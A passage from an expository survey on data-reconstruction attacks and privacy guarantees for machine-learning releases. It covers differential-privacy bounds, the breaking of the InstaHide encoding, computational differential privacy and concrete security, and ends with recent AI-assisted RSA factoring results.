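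Cairney-Leeming and colleagues analyse an attack on linear regression to show that reconstruction becomes possible once ρ is well above d. The owner limits the influence of large prediction errors, trains to the minimum and adds Gaussian noise to the weights. The attacker uses the same equation as in the exact calculation, but with the noisy weights. The known part v then points approximately along the missing record or in the opposite direction, and the attacker rescales it to a typical length. For reasonable training settings, the relative error is at most a constant times d/ρ. The attacker then only has to choose the sign, which for an image means choosing between a picture and its negative.

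So reconstruction becomes possible when ρ is of the same order as d, at least for this model. The lower bound applies to every private procedure, but the attack works only against linear regression with noise added after training. The attack takes one pass through the known records, so a limit on computing time would not change this threshold.

Real data usually vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. If all records lie in an s-dimensional subspace that the attacker knows, the attacker can discard the noise outside it, and the threshold falls from d to s. For photographs with 3,072 values each that vary in only 100 directions known to the attacker, ρ = 500 is well above the threshold, though an owner who counted coordinates might consider it safe.

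Cairney-Leeming and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by estimating the main directions of variation from the known records. The error depended mainly on ρ/s, as predicted. With only ten directions, the error stopped falling even at large ρ, because ten directions cannot capture a whole photograph. Real images therefore have no single threshold, and the reconstruction may go from blurred to sharp as the privacy budget grows.

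To apply such a bound, an owner needs to know how uncertain the attacker is about real images. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, estimate this uncertainty from a sample of similar images, with a stated level of confidence. They combine it with a limit on the information that DP-SGD reveals, which they calculate from the noise and the share of records used at each step. The owner can do this before training. On four image datasets, the resulting bounds ruled out perfect reconstruction even at some values of ε above 10. Bourne and Allison can also measure error by visual features instead of pixels. Their guarantee concerns the average error over the population, so reconstructions of some people's images could still be much more accurate than average.

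### How many releases an attacker needs

An attacker can average out the noise by collecting several releases trained on the same data. *On the Query Complexity of Training Data Reconstruction in Private Learning* (Mukherjee and Lokam, 2023) calculates how many releases the informed adversary needs. The paper calls each release a query, meaning a complete new run of the training procedure with fresh noise. Questions put to a finished model don't count, because the answers are further processing of a single release. An owner who retrains on the same records and releases the model every week gives the attacker 52 queries a year.

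If the two most different possible records are a distance Δ apart, the worst-case expected squared error after n queries is at least

(Δ²/8) × (2(1 − δ) / (e^ε + 1))^n.

To reduce the typical error to 1% of Δ with δ = 0, the attacker needs at least 140 queries at ε = 0.1 and at least 12 at ε = 1. At ε = 10, the formula doesn't rule out success with a single query.

This bound does not include the dimension of the data. Its proof considers only an attacker who must tell the two most distant records apart, so the bound is really a limit on membership inference. Mukherjee and Lokam show that the bound cannot be improved in general, because it is tight up to a constant when only two records are possible.

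Dimension does matter under metric differential privacy, which replaces the factor e^ε with e^(ε × distance), so similar records are hard to tell apart but less similar ones get less protection. For records of d real numbers, the attacker needs at least on the order of d/(ε²β²) queries to reach an expected squared error of β². Halving β takes four times as many queries, as expected when averaging noise. An attack by Mukherjee and Lokam comes within a logarithmic factor of this lower bound.

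As with the noisy database, these limits hold whatever the attacker's computing power.

### Making the attacker its own baseline

All the bounds on success rates depend on the baseline, and an unrealistically low baseline makes a release look safer than it is. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an owner could exploit this. A baseline can also be too high, as Cohen and colleagues show by extending their Mona Lisa example.

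Suppose the missing record is the Mona Lisa with probability one half, and otherwise a photograph of one of a million citizens, all equally likely. Always guessing "the Mona Lisa" is right half the time, so the baseline κ is 0.5. Now suppose an attack recovers the photograph perfectly whenever the record shows a citizen, but outputs a random citizen's photograph when the record is the Mona Lisa. This attack also succeeds half the time, so it looks no better than the baseline, although it exposes every citizen it is used against. If the baseline were close to 100%, no attack could exceed it meaningfully.

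Cohen and colleagues first considered counting an output only if its probability of matching a fresh dataset was at most some threshold τ. But no single τ works in every case. If half of all datasets contain the Mona Lisa, τ must be below one half to exclude it. If the data are random bits and the attacker has to name one bit and its value, every guess matches fresh data half the time, so with τ below one half, even an attack that was always right would not count.

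Their solution, Narcissus resiliency, compares each attack with itself. The owner draws a dataset S, and the attacker produces an output z from the release M(S). Let T be a fresh dataset from the same source, and let R(S, z) = 1 mean that z is a valid reconstruction of something in S. The release is resilient if, for every attack and every data distribution under consideration,

Pr[R(S, z) = 1] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R(T, z) = 1] + δ.

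The attacker sees only M(S) in both cases, so it cannot adjust its answer to the fresh data.

Someone who always outputs the Mona Lisa succeeds equally often on S and T, so this is not a breach. The attack on citizens succeeds half the time on S, but it succeeds on T only if the fresh record shows the same citizen, which has probability one in two million. The ratio of the two success rates is a million, so with δ = 0 the inequality holds only if ε is at least 13.8. Swanberg and colleagues use a similar comparison in their bound, where p is the probability that the attacker's actual guess would match a fresh record.

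With suitable choices of R and the data distributions, Narcissus resiliency can express differential privacy and resistance to membership inference, as well as weaker guarantees. For example, Cohen and colleagues give a deterministic method of answering a counting question that satisfies one version of the definition, which differential privacy would not allow. If the definition covers only attackers with limited time, it can also describe the security of encryption. Researchers have relaxed differential privacy in a similar way.

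### Is the attacker too strong?

Many owners resist differential privacy because it lowers accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy fell by 32 percentage points between no privacy and ε = 1, even though most of the network had been trained on public data. Margaryan and Gupta argue that much of the noise is unnecessary for preventing reconstruction. Standard differential privacy has to hide the replacement of a record by any other, however different. Their alternative, Ball-DP, hides only replacements within a chosen distance r.

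Across seven datasets at ε = 2, this raised average accuracy by 0.57 to 36.47 percentage points for a typical choice of r. In tests with ten candidates, attackers identified the missing record about as often as under standard differential privacy. But those candidates all lay within the chosen distance, and an attacker may be able to rule out everything further away. The guarantee in these experiments also did not cover changes to a record's label. Ball-DP is therefore useful only if learning roughly what a record looks like would do no harm.

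Critics of differential privacy also object that it assumes an unrealistically strong attacker, one with unlimited computing time and knowledge of all the other records. The evidence in this section supports the objection mainly for the second assumption. The exact calculation for regression and the attack near the dimension threshold both run quickly, and the attack on DP-SGD came close to the limit for an unbounded adversary when there were ten candidates. In these cases, assuming an attacker with limited computing time would have justified little or no reduction in noise.

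Assuming the attacker knows less could justify a larger reduction. An attacker who is missing two records cannot solve the regression equation, and Balle and colleagues suggest that owners might consider what an attacker doesn't know when choosing the baseline. However, an owner can rarely check what an attacker knows, and people whose records are in the data may share them.

Computing time may matter more for neural networks when the attacker has no short list of candidates. The best attack that Hayes and colleagues tried without such a list began to work well only when ε was between 100 and 1,000 for MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. The attack's error was far above the theoretical lower bound they compared it with. It is not clear how much of this gap a better attack could close.

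## InstaHide: a defence that relied on the cost of the obvious search

An owner may forgo a guarantee such as differential privacy when the best known attack on a release is far too slow to run. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) relied on an argument of this kind for *InstaHide*, which scrambles training images in a way that still lets a neural network learn from them. They argued that unscrambling an image would take an enormous search, but other researchers avoided the search and recovered the images in a few hours.

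Huang and colleagues designed InstaHide mainly for federated learning, in which several parties, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their raw data. The attacker sees the scrambled images, called encodings, not a trained model. In many federated systems an attacker would see only gradients computed from the encodings, but anyone who has the encodings can compute those gradients, so Huang and colleagues analysed the encodings themselves.

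To encode a private image, the owner scales all pixel values so that they can be positive or negative, and then:

1. Picks a second private image at random, and k − 2 images from a large public collection.
2. Takes a weighted average of the k images, with random weights that add up to 1.
3. Flips the sign of each pixel with probability one half.
4. Averages the labels of the two private images with the same weights.

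Suppose k = 4, and the two private images have values of 0.5 and −0.2 at one pixel, while the two public images have values of 0.8 and −0.6. With weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted average is 0.34, so the encoding contains either 0.34 or −0.34 at that pixel.

The owner encodes every image again for each pass through the training data, using new random choices each time. A network can still learn from the encoded images. With k = 6, a CIFAR-10 classifier was 89.8% accurate, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training and 72.0% for a differentially private method.

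### The designers' estimate

Huang and colleagues considered an attacker who tries to undo a single encoding by finding either the public images or the pattern of sign flips. With about 10 million public images, there are roughly 10^(7(k − 2)) combinations, or 10^14 for k = 4 and 10^28 for k = 6. A small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values has 2^3072 possible sign patterns. They suggested that this naive attack "may be best possible".

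Their reason was a resemblance to the known hard problem of finding which k vectors in a long list add up to a given sum. Under a common assumption in complexity theory, any algorithm that solves one version of this problem in general needs time that grows exponentially with k or with the length of the vectors. This bound applies to the worst case, and Huang and colleagues acknowledged that images are not worst-case vectors.

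The InstaHide paper describes a shortcut for attacking images without sign flips. If a mixture contains one private image and three public ones, there are more than 10^20 sets of three public images to try. But the attacker can test each public image separately, with the same inner-product test that reveals membership in a plain average. This takes only 10 million steps. InstaHide flips signs at random to block this attack.

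Even in the worst case, there is sometimes a faster search than the obvious one. According to an appendix to the paper, finding k numbers with a given sum in a list of n takes about n^(k/2) steps, compared with n^k for the obvious search. For four items out of 10 million, that is 10^14 steps instead of 10^28.

### Recovering the images

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, attacked InstaHide without searching for the signs or the public images. Random sign flips hide whether a pixel was positive or negative, but not its size. The attacker can undo their effect by taking absolute values, which turns both 0.34 and −0.34 into 0.34. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, shows a picture of a cat that is very hard to make out after the sign flips but clearly recognisable once he takes absolute values.

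The designers had published a test for attackers, the *InstaHide Challenge* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020). It consists of 5,000 encodings of 100 secret images, 50 for each image, with k = 6. Carlini and colleagues trained a neural network to detect whether two encodings share a private image. They could make unlimited training examples because anyone can encode public photographs. The network classified 91% of unseen pairs correctly.

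That accuracy is too low to trust a single match. Each encoding contains two private images, so it shares one with about 200 of the other encodings. If the network errs equally often on pairs that share an image and pairs that don't, it will find about 180 of these and wrongly flag about 430 others. The attack therefore compares each encoding with a group of encodings. If errors were independent, an unrelated encoding would match most members of a group of nine only about once in 1,800 comparisons.

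The attackers built 100 groups, one per private image, by repeatedly adding to each group the encoding that scored highest against its current members. A second network, which compares an encoding with four members of a group at once, was right 96% of the time. They then assigned every encoding to exactly two groups.

After that, the attackers could solve for the pixels. The published labels reveal the weights of the two private images, except when both have the same label, in which case the attackers assumed equal weights. If the private images have the values a and b at some pixel, and the encoding has the value v, then

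|λ₁a + λ₂b + e| = |v|,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights and e is the contribution of the public images. The challenge gives 5,000 such equations for the 100 private values at each position. The attackers used gradient descent to find the values that make the contributions e as small as possible overall. The public images differ from one encoding to the next, so they act like random noise and largely average out.

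The attack recovered nearly all the detail in the 100 images, though not every pixel exactly. On the challenge's leaderboard, its best entry has a structural similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical. The leaderboard lists a running time of two hours on a GPU and two hours on a CPU, plus ten hours of preparation on a GPU. Carlini put the GPU rental cost at under $20.

Exhaustive search did succeed against the random number generator in the designers' software, which had only 2^32 possible seeds. Checking a seed took about 0.1 milliseconds, so Carlini and colleagues could try them all in 120 hours of processor time. The right seed revealed every sign flip and weight. The flaw is easy to fix, and it would not have mattered if the owner had published absolute values instead of flipping signs.

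Mixing in more public images would not have stopped the main attack. Each extra image makes the obvious search 10 million times larger, but Carlini and colleagues found that their reconstructions improved as more images were mixed in, because the sum of many public images looks more like random noise.

### An attack on a single encoding

The main attack needs many encodings of each image, but Carlini and colleagues also built one that needs only a single encoding. It assumes that the attacker has the public images and knows what kind of private images to expect. A neural network first estimates the missing signs, much as networks colour black-and-white photographs. The attacker then finds the public image most similar to the result, subtracts it, and repeats until only the private image is left.

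The attack was tested on 100 encodings, each a mixture of one private image and three images from a public set of 9,900. It found all three public images in 69% of cases, and the private image could then be reconstructed nearly perfectly. An exhaustive search would have to check about 160 billion sets of three, but the attack makes only about 30,000 comparisons.

Huang and colleagues had tried a similar attack with much less success. They used k = 6 and mixed in random crops of 10,000 public images. A list of the 100 most likely candidates included at least one correct image only about 5% of the time. The single-encoding attack is therefore good evidence against using k = 4 with whole public images, but weaker evidence against the settings that the designers recommended.

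The attacker searches the public images by checking whether each one is an ingredient of the mixture, much like a membership test. Because the test detects each ingredient separately, finding three takes three passes through the list of images. If it detected only a complete and correct set, the attacker would have to try the sets one by one.

The similarity network in the main attack compares pairs of encodings, so the attacker doesn't need to guess private images and test them. The 5,000 encodings form about 12.5 million pairs, no matter how many private images are possible. A match reveals only that two encodings share an image, and the attacker must solve the equations to recover that image.

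### The designers' reply

In a later version of their paper, Huang and colleagues replied that the main attack applies to the most vulnerable use of InstaHide, where the encodings are public. In federated learning, an attacker might first have to recover the encodings from gradients. They also noted that the attack's running time grows as the cube of the number of images. In a talk, *How to allow deep learning on your data without revealing your data* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020), they estimated that attacking the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 would take more than 2,000 hours on a graphics processor. They conceded that the attack suggests the original hardness argument fails when an attacker has many encodings of the same image, and conjectured instead that recovering n private images takes at least on the order of n³ steps.

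The point about gradients is fair, since the attack was not tested on them. Cubic time is much weaker protection. At the rental price Carlini gives, 2,000 hours would cost about $3,300. Even if the new conjecture is true, n³ is only about 10^14 for 50,000 images, far below the 2^64 trials that large installations can run.

Carlini mainly objected that InstaHide's designers never defined the privacy they claimed it provided, so they could answer any successful attack by narrowing the claim. *Fantastyc* (2024), a design for federated learning, still advises participants to apply InstaHide to their data.

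### Upper and lower bounds

The figure of 10^28 is the amount of computation that one particular attack requires. It is an upper bound on what an attacker needs, because anyone can run that search, and each faster attack lowers the bound. A guarantee needs a lower bound, meaning a proof that every attack, including those nobody has thought of, requires at least a certain amount of computation. Everyday encryption has no such unconditional proof either, but its security claims are precise, and cryptographers have spent decades trying to refute them.

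As with the census tables, hardness in the worst case does not protect typical data. *Symmetric Sparse Boolean Matrix Factorization and Applications* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2021) studies how to work out which private images went into which encodings. (Song is also one of InstaHide's designers.) The attacker starts from a table showing which encodings share a private image. If each encoding mixes three or more private images, even deciding whether an arbitrary table could have arisen this way is NP-hard. But InstaHide picks its images at random, and the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for random mixtures. It needs a number of encodings roughly proportional to the number of private images. Given an error-free similarity test, the algorithm also recovers the magnitudes of the largest pixel values.

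An owner can easily defeat the main attack by randomly altering the images before encoding them, but *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* presents an attack that still recovers the images.

### What an encoding can hide

Carlini and colleagues also prove a limit on the privacy of any encoding from which a model can learn. Their attacker runs in polynomial time and tries to tell which of two datasets, differing in one record, the owner encoded. If the encoding supports learning both a yes-or-no rule and its opposite, the attacker can train a model on the encoded data and see which rule it learned. Changing n records labelled by one rule into records labelled by the opposite rule, one record at a time, takes on the order of n steps, so at least one step must give the attacker an advantage of at least the order of 1/n.

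This rules out protection as strong as standard encryption, but an advantage of 1/n is tiny for 50,000 images, and differential privacy also allows it. A second theorem is more damaging for methods like InstaHide, which encode images so that a model can learn many different things from them. Suppose a model can predict 100 unrelated yes-or-no properties of an image from its encoding, each with 80% accuracy. The predictions will match the true image on about 80 properties and an unrelated image on about 50, so an attacker can usually tell which of the two the owner encoded.

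Neither theorem rules out an encoding that prevents reconstruction. A single InstaHide encoding can protect its images even from an unbounded adversary. *On InstaHide, Phase Retrieval, and Sparse Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) considers an equal mixture of two private images whose d pixels are independent Gaussian values. Swapping the two images' values at any set of pixels leaves the encoding unchanged, so 2^d pairs of images are equally likely to have produced it. The protection disappears when there are many encodings. *InstaHide's Sample Complexity When Mixing Two Private Images* (2020) shows that on the order of n log n encodings are enough to recover all n private images.

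*Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) proves lower bounds on reconstruction error for a broad class of encoders, mainly neural networks. The bounds hold even for an adversary with unlimited computing power who knows the encoder and the data distribution. For an encoder that adds no noise, the bound depends on which directions of variation it always discards and how well the attacker can guess them from the data distribution. If an image has 3,072 independent standard Gaussian values and the encoder keeps only 1,000 directions, the average squared error is at least 67% of the error from guessing the mean. If a noise-free encoder keeps some information about every direction, the bound is zero.

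## A release that holds its data in encrypted form

An InstaHide encoding must keep enough of an image for a network to learn from it. Ordinary encryption has no such requirement, so it is a clearer example of a release that completely determines its data but still protects them from anyone with limited time.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records of 20 bits each. It publishes a differentially private count of the patients with some disease, along with a file of all 1,000 records encrypted under a random 128-bit key that it then deletes. The file has no practical use, since no one can read it, but the example shows how far protection against feasible attacks can differ from protection against unbounded adversaries.

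### Trying every key

An attacker who lists datasets faces 2^20,000 possibilities. Listing keys is much quicker because there are only 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The attacker decrypts the file with each key and keeps any result that looks like hospital records. At 10^12 keys a second, trying them all takes about 10^19 years.

The attacker also has to recognise the right key, which is possible if the data are redundant. Suppose the last bit of every record is a check bit, determined by the other 19. A wrong key turns the file into what look like random bits, which pass all 1,000 checks with probability 2^−1,000, so almost certainly only the right key passes. If the records were 20,000 fair coin flips, every decryption would look equally plausible, but an attacker who already knew ten of the records could recognise the key by those 200 bits. An informed adversary with unlimited time therefore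 always succeeds.

This works only because the key is much shorter than the data. If the hospital combined the records with a key of 20,000 random bits, one for each bit of data, every possible dataset would fit the file equally well, so even an unbounded adversary would learn nothing from it.

The file also resists membership inference. Even an attacker with a complete candidate dataset cannot test it without searching the keys, because the same dataset encrypts differently under each key. With the published hashes described earlier, anyone could test a single candidate record instantly.

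### Why the release fails differential privacy

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be the set of all releases whose file decrypts to D under some key. If the hospital's data are D, the release is always in S. If the data are D′, it is in S only if one key turns D′ into the same file that another key makes from D. There are 2^256 pairs of keys but 2^20,000 possible files, so with a good cipher there is almost certainly no such pair. The inequality that defines differential privacy becomes

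1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ,

which forces δ to be 1. That is no guarantee at all, however much noise the hospital adds to the count.

Now limit the attacker to t steps. Suppose that replacing the encrypted records with 20,000 encrypted zeros changes the probability of any answer this attacker might give by at most α. This is the usual meaning of a secure cipher. We can then get from D to D′ in three steps:

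1. Replace the encrypted records of D with encrypted zeros, which changes the probability of an answer by at most α.
2. Compute the noisy count from D′ instead of D, which changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε.
3. Replace the encrypted zeros with the encrypted records of D′, which again changes the probability by at most α.

For an attacker A who answers 1 or 0, this gives

Pr[A(M(D)) = 1] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(M(D′)) = 1] + (1 + e^ε) × α.

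If trying keys is the best attack on the cipher, an attacker who makes 2^64 trials finds the key with probability 2^−64, so α is about 5 × 10^−20. With ε = 1, the last term is about 2 × 10^−19, so the release is practically as private against this attacker as the count alone.

### Computational differential privacy

Beimel, Nissim and Omri proposed a definition that covers such cases in 2008, and Mironov, Pandey, Reingold and Vadhan extended it in 2009. Ghazi, Ilango and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy*, state it for a family of releases M_k, one for each value of a security parameter k, such as the length of the key. The family satisfies computational differential privacy if, for every polynomial-time attacker A and every pair of datasets that differ in one record,

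Pr[A(M_k(D)) = 1] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(M_k(D′)) = 1] + negl(k).

Here negl(k) is a negligible function, one that eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k. For example, 2^−k is negligible but k^−100 is not. Without the words "polynomial-time", the definition would be ordinary differential privacy with a negligible δ.

The definition needs the negligible term. Meisingseth and Rechberger (2025), in *SoK: Computational and Distributed Differential Privacy for MPC*, prove that if the term is zero, the definition becomes equivalent to ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0. The hospital's encrypted file would not meet that standard. An attacker can guess a single key, decrypt the file with it, and answer 1 only if the result is D. This takes almost no time, and the attacker answers 1 with probability 2^−128 if the data are D and with probability zero if they are D′. Multiplying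 zero by e^ε still gives zero, so no value of ε satisfies the definition without the negligible term.

Many real systems that claim differential privacy satisfy only the computational version. The strict definition assumes truly random noise, but software usually generates noise from a short random seed. Suppose an owner adds noise generated from a 128-bit seed to a million weights, and an informed adversary has two candidates for the missing record. The adversary retrains with each candidate and subtracts the result from the release, which gives two possible lists of noise values. 128-bit seeds can produce at most 2^128 different lists, so almost certainly only the true candidate gives a list that some seed could have produced. An unbounded adversary can identify that candidate by trying every seed. In *Limits of Computational Differential Privacy in the Client/Server Setting*, Groce, Katz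 and Yerukhimovich give this kind of noise as an example of a release that is intuitively secure but fails the strict definition.

An efficient reconstruction or membership attack that clearly beats the baseline shows that a release is not computationally private. But Cohen and colleagues point out that a release can violate computational differential privacy by revealing a single unimportant bit about one record, so a violation doesn't imply that anyone can reconstruct the data.

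### One-way functions

A one-way function f is easy to compute, but given f(x) for a random x, no polynomial-time attacker has more than a negligible chance of finding any input that produces the same output. Cohen and colleagues show that one-wayness is a special case of Narcissus resiliency, which compares an attack's success on the real data with its success on fresh data.

The owner's dataset is a random string x, and the release is f(x). An attacker's output z counts as a valid reconstruction of x if f(z) = f(x). The attacker runs in polynomial time, and the definition allows a negligible difference between its success rates on the real and the fresh data. Cohen and colleagues prove that the release is resilient with ε = 0 exactly when f is one-way, provided that no single output of f is likely. This condition is needed to exclude cases such as a constant function. If f always outputs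 0, any z is a valid reconstruction of both the real and the fresh data, so the release is resilient even though f is trivial to invert.

The treatment of encryption is similar. The owner encrypts one of two known messages, chosen by a coin flip, and the attacker guesses which. A guess that is right about the real message is wrong about the other one, so the two success rates add up to 1. Resilience therefore means that the attacker guesses correctly with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount.

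A one-way function may still reveal part of a record. If g is one-way, then a function that publishes the first half of a record openly and applies g to the second half is also one-way, because an attacker still can't find a complete matching input. An owner who cares about parts of a record needs a criterion that counts recovering those parts as reconstruction.

Narcissus resiliency can also fail when there is a second release. In an example from the same paper, the data are two random strings of bits, x and y, and the attacker wants x. One release is y itself. The other has a 1 wherever x and y differ and a 0 elsewhere, which in effect encrypts x with y as the key. Neither release alone reveals anything about x, but an attacker with both can recover all of it.

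### What the weaker guarantee permits

The encrypted file adds nothing useful to the hospital's release. If the hospital had encrypted zeros instead, no user would have noticed, and the release would have been differentially private in the ordinary sense. Researchers therefore asked whether computational differential privacy ever lets an owner publish something useful that ordinary differential privacy does not allow.

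Cryptography can make the published answer more accurate when several parties hold the data and don't trust one another. Suppose two hospitals each hold one secret bit and want to publish whether the bits differ, with ε = 1. Without cryptography, each hospital has to randomise its bit before sharing it. Each randomised bit is right 73% of the time, so the published answer is right only 61% of the time. With a cryptographic protocol, the hospitals can compute the answer jointly without revealing their bits and randomise it once, so the published answer is right 73% of the time. According to the formulas that Meisingseth and Rechberger collect, each figure is the best possible for its setting.

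When a single owner holds all the data, the results are mostly negative. Groce and colleagues consider releases that consist of a fixed number of numerical answers, with accuracy measured by standard measures of average error. They prove that adding a little uniform noise makes any computationally private method of this kind differentially private, with almost no loss of accuracy or speed.

The proof divides the possible answers into small boxes. A polynomial-time attacker can check whether an answer falls in a given box, so two neighbouring datasets must lead to each box with probabilities that nearly satisfy differential privacy. The extra noise hides any finer pattern within a box. A single average between 0 and 100, in steps of 0.01, needs only 10,000 boxes, so the tiny discrepancies stay small in total. A thousand such averages would need 10^4,000 boxes, too many for the proof to keep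 that total small. The theorem therefore doesn't cover synthetic datasets, classifiers, neural networks with millions of weights, or large numbers of queries answered together.

Their second result, which applies to any task, is that an owner gains nothing from a construction that would work with any one-way function and uses the function only by computing its outputs. Such a construction would also have to work with a random function that the owner generates on the spot and keeps secret. The release would then be just as useful, and private even from an unbounded adversary. Meisingseth and Rechberger (2025), in *Relating Definitions of Computational Differential Privacy in Wider Parameter Regimes*, show that both barriers remain when δ is larger than negligible.

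Fast attacks are another reason many statistical tasks gain nothing from the computational definition. Dinur and Nissim's linear-programming attack runs in polynomial time, so a database that answers too many questions too accurately fails this definition too. The membership test that exposes accurate learners in mean estimation also runs in polynomial time, so those learners fail it as well. However, Ghazi and colleagues note that some limits on differential privacy come from comparing more datasets than a polynomial-time attacker could go through, and these limits may not apply to the computational version.

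Bun, Chen and Vadhan (2016), in *Separating computational and statistical differential privacy in the client-server model*, found the first task for a single owner where the two definitions differ. Under plausible assumptions, an owner can solve it in polynomial time with computational differential privacy but not with ordinary differential privacy. An owner with unlimited time could also do so with the ordinary definition, so the weaker, computational definition saves computing time but does not improve accuracy.

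### A program that recognises the data

In 2023, Ghazi and colleagues went further with a task that is impossible under ordinary differential privacy, however long the owner computes. The owner has n bits of data and must publish a program that approximately recognises them. The program must output yes for the true data and no for every string that differs from them in more than n^0.9 places. For 10 billion bits, that threshold is 1 billion places, or 10%.

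An unbounded adversary can break any such release by exhaustive search. The adversary runs the program on every string of n bits until it accepts one, and that string has at least 90% of the bits right. If the bits are random, differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0 limits an adversary to getting at most 73% of them right on average, so no differentially private method can reliably solve the task. A polynomial-time adversary can't try all 2^n strings, so this argument doesn't rule out computational differential privacy.

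The attacker must still not be able to find an accepted string by a quicker route. The construction prevents this in several ways:

- The owner builds the program with randomised response, a method that flips each bit of the data with a fixed probability.
- The program reveals information only on strings with a particular hash value. A polynomial-time attacker can find only a limited number of these, so it cannot close in on the data by adjusting its guesses in response to earlier answers.
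- An obfuscator scrambles the program, so that reading the code helps no more than running it.
- A special kind of proof convinces users that the program meets the requirements, without revealing how.

The task is artificial, and the owner has to solve it only for datasets with the right hash value. The result also depends on three cryptographic assumptions. Ghazi and colleagues consider all three plausible but acknowledge that it is controversial whether the obfuscator exists in its general form. Meisingseth and Rechberger's survey still lists a separation on a more natural task as an open problem. Their other 2025 paper finds a natural task that separates two definitions, but both definitions are computational.

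So there is no known case where a single owner could publish more accurate everyday statistics, or train a more accurate model, by switching to the computational definition. For these purposes, the stronger guarantee may lose no more accuracy than the computational one, which is a good argument for keeping it.

### Polynomial time and a single model

"Polynomial time" describes only how an attack's running time grows with the size of the problem, so it doesn't determine how long an attack on one model of fixed size takes. For images of d = 784 pixels, a polynomial attack that takes d^10 steps needs about 9 × 10^28 steps, or nearly three billion years at 10^12 steps a second. At the same speed, an exponential attack that takes 2^(d/20) steps would finish in under a second.

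Factoring provided an example in November 2026. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) describes six AI-generated papers from Google Research that proved the running time of the number field sieve, the standard method for factoring large numbers, without relying on unproven assumptions. The proof doesn't make the method faster, so recommended key lengths stay the same.

Cryptographers deal with this by stating concrete security. Instead of calling a cipher secure against polynomial-time attackers, they bound the success of every attacker who has a given number of steps. The same form can be applied to the definition of reconstruction robustness by Balle and colleagues. The result below is such an application and not an established definition. For a missing record Z drawn from a stated prior, every attacker A with the stated access, at most t steps and at most q queries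 must satisfy

Pr[ℓ(Z, A's output) ≤ η] ≤ γ,

where ℓ and η are the error measure and tolerance from that definition, and γ may now depend on t and q. The table fills in these terms for the hospital, with ε = 1.

| Term | For the hospital's release |
|---|---|
| Time t | 2^64 trial decryptions |
| Queries q | None, because everything is public |
| Access | The noisy count, the encrypted file and the cipher, but not the key |
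| Prior | The attacker knows 999 records, and the last has 2^20 equally likely values |
| Success | Every bit of the missing record is right |
| Baseline | About 1 in 1,050,000 |
| Bound γ | About 1 in 386,000, if the cipher is secure |

The bound is the earlier one for differential privacy, e^ε × κ + δ, with δ replaced by (1 + e^ε) × α. The same argument works because the owner can quickly check whether a reconstruction is right, but it would fail if checking took longer than the attacker's time limit.

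Leaving out any of these terms can make the claim misleading. The time t should include preparation, such as training the simulated classifiers in Maciazek and Allison's attack, even if the attacker can spread that work over many targets. An attacker could also store prepared answers in its program, so cryptographers usually count the program's length as part of its time. For a model behind an interface, q has to cover all cooperating users, as it did for Dinur and Nissim's database. An average success rate should come with figures for the people most at risk.

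### Bounds and attack curves

Most model owners have no value of γ to report, but they can run the best known attacks with increasing amounts of computation and plot the success rate. The tests of Pythia on Enron emails gave two points on such a curve, one for a single greedy attempt per email and one for up to 500,000 random tries.

A proved bound gives an upper limit on an attacker's success, and a measured curve gives a lower limit on the best attacker's success, since anyone can run the same attack. The true risk is somewhere between the two. A curve that stays near zero may mean that the model is safe or that nobody has found the right attack, and extending it to larger budgets assumes that attackers will keep using the same method.

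| Evidence | Attackers covered | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy with truly random noise | All, for any t | An error in the proof or the software |
| A bound that assumes a secure cipher | All, up to the stated t | A better attack on the cipher |
| A curve of the best known attack | Only those who use the attacks tested | Any better attack |

The second kind of evidence needs a reduction, which here turns any successful attack on the release into an attack on the cipher. The more steps the reduction adds, the weaker the guarantee. If it turned a reconstruction attack of t steps into an attack on the cipher of 2^40 × t steps, a cipher that resists attacks of 2^128 steps would guarantee protection only against reconstruction attacks of up to 2^88 steps. The hospital's reduction adds very little, because its attack on the cipher only has to run the reconstruction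 attack and compute a noisy count.

### A release stays public

An owner cannot recall a published file, and a key search that takes too long today may become feasible as computers get faster. The next table shows how long it takes to try every key, now and in 50 years if the attacker's speed doubles every two years.

| Key length | At 10^12 keys a second | After 50 years of doubling |
|---|---|---|
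| 64 bits | 214 days | About half a second |
| 80 bits | 38,000 years | 10 hours |
| 128 bits | 10^19 years | 3 × 10^11 years |

Faster computers therefore seriously threaten the 80-bit key but not the 128-bit one. Better algorithms are harder to plan for, and several results from late 2026 concern RSA, a widely used form of encryption that anyone able to factor a large number could break. In September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to adapt factoring software for graphics processors and factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that this took ten days and about 30 years of processor time. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes it as the second factoring record in 16 days but considers 2048-bit keys still out of reach for ordinary computers.

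In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys themselves. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports a 3.5-fold reduction in computing costs and about four billion queries for each forged signature. The operator of a signing system can limit the number of queries, but this can't stop someone from factoring a public key.

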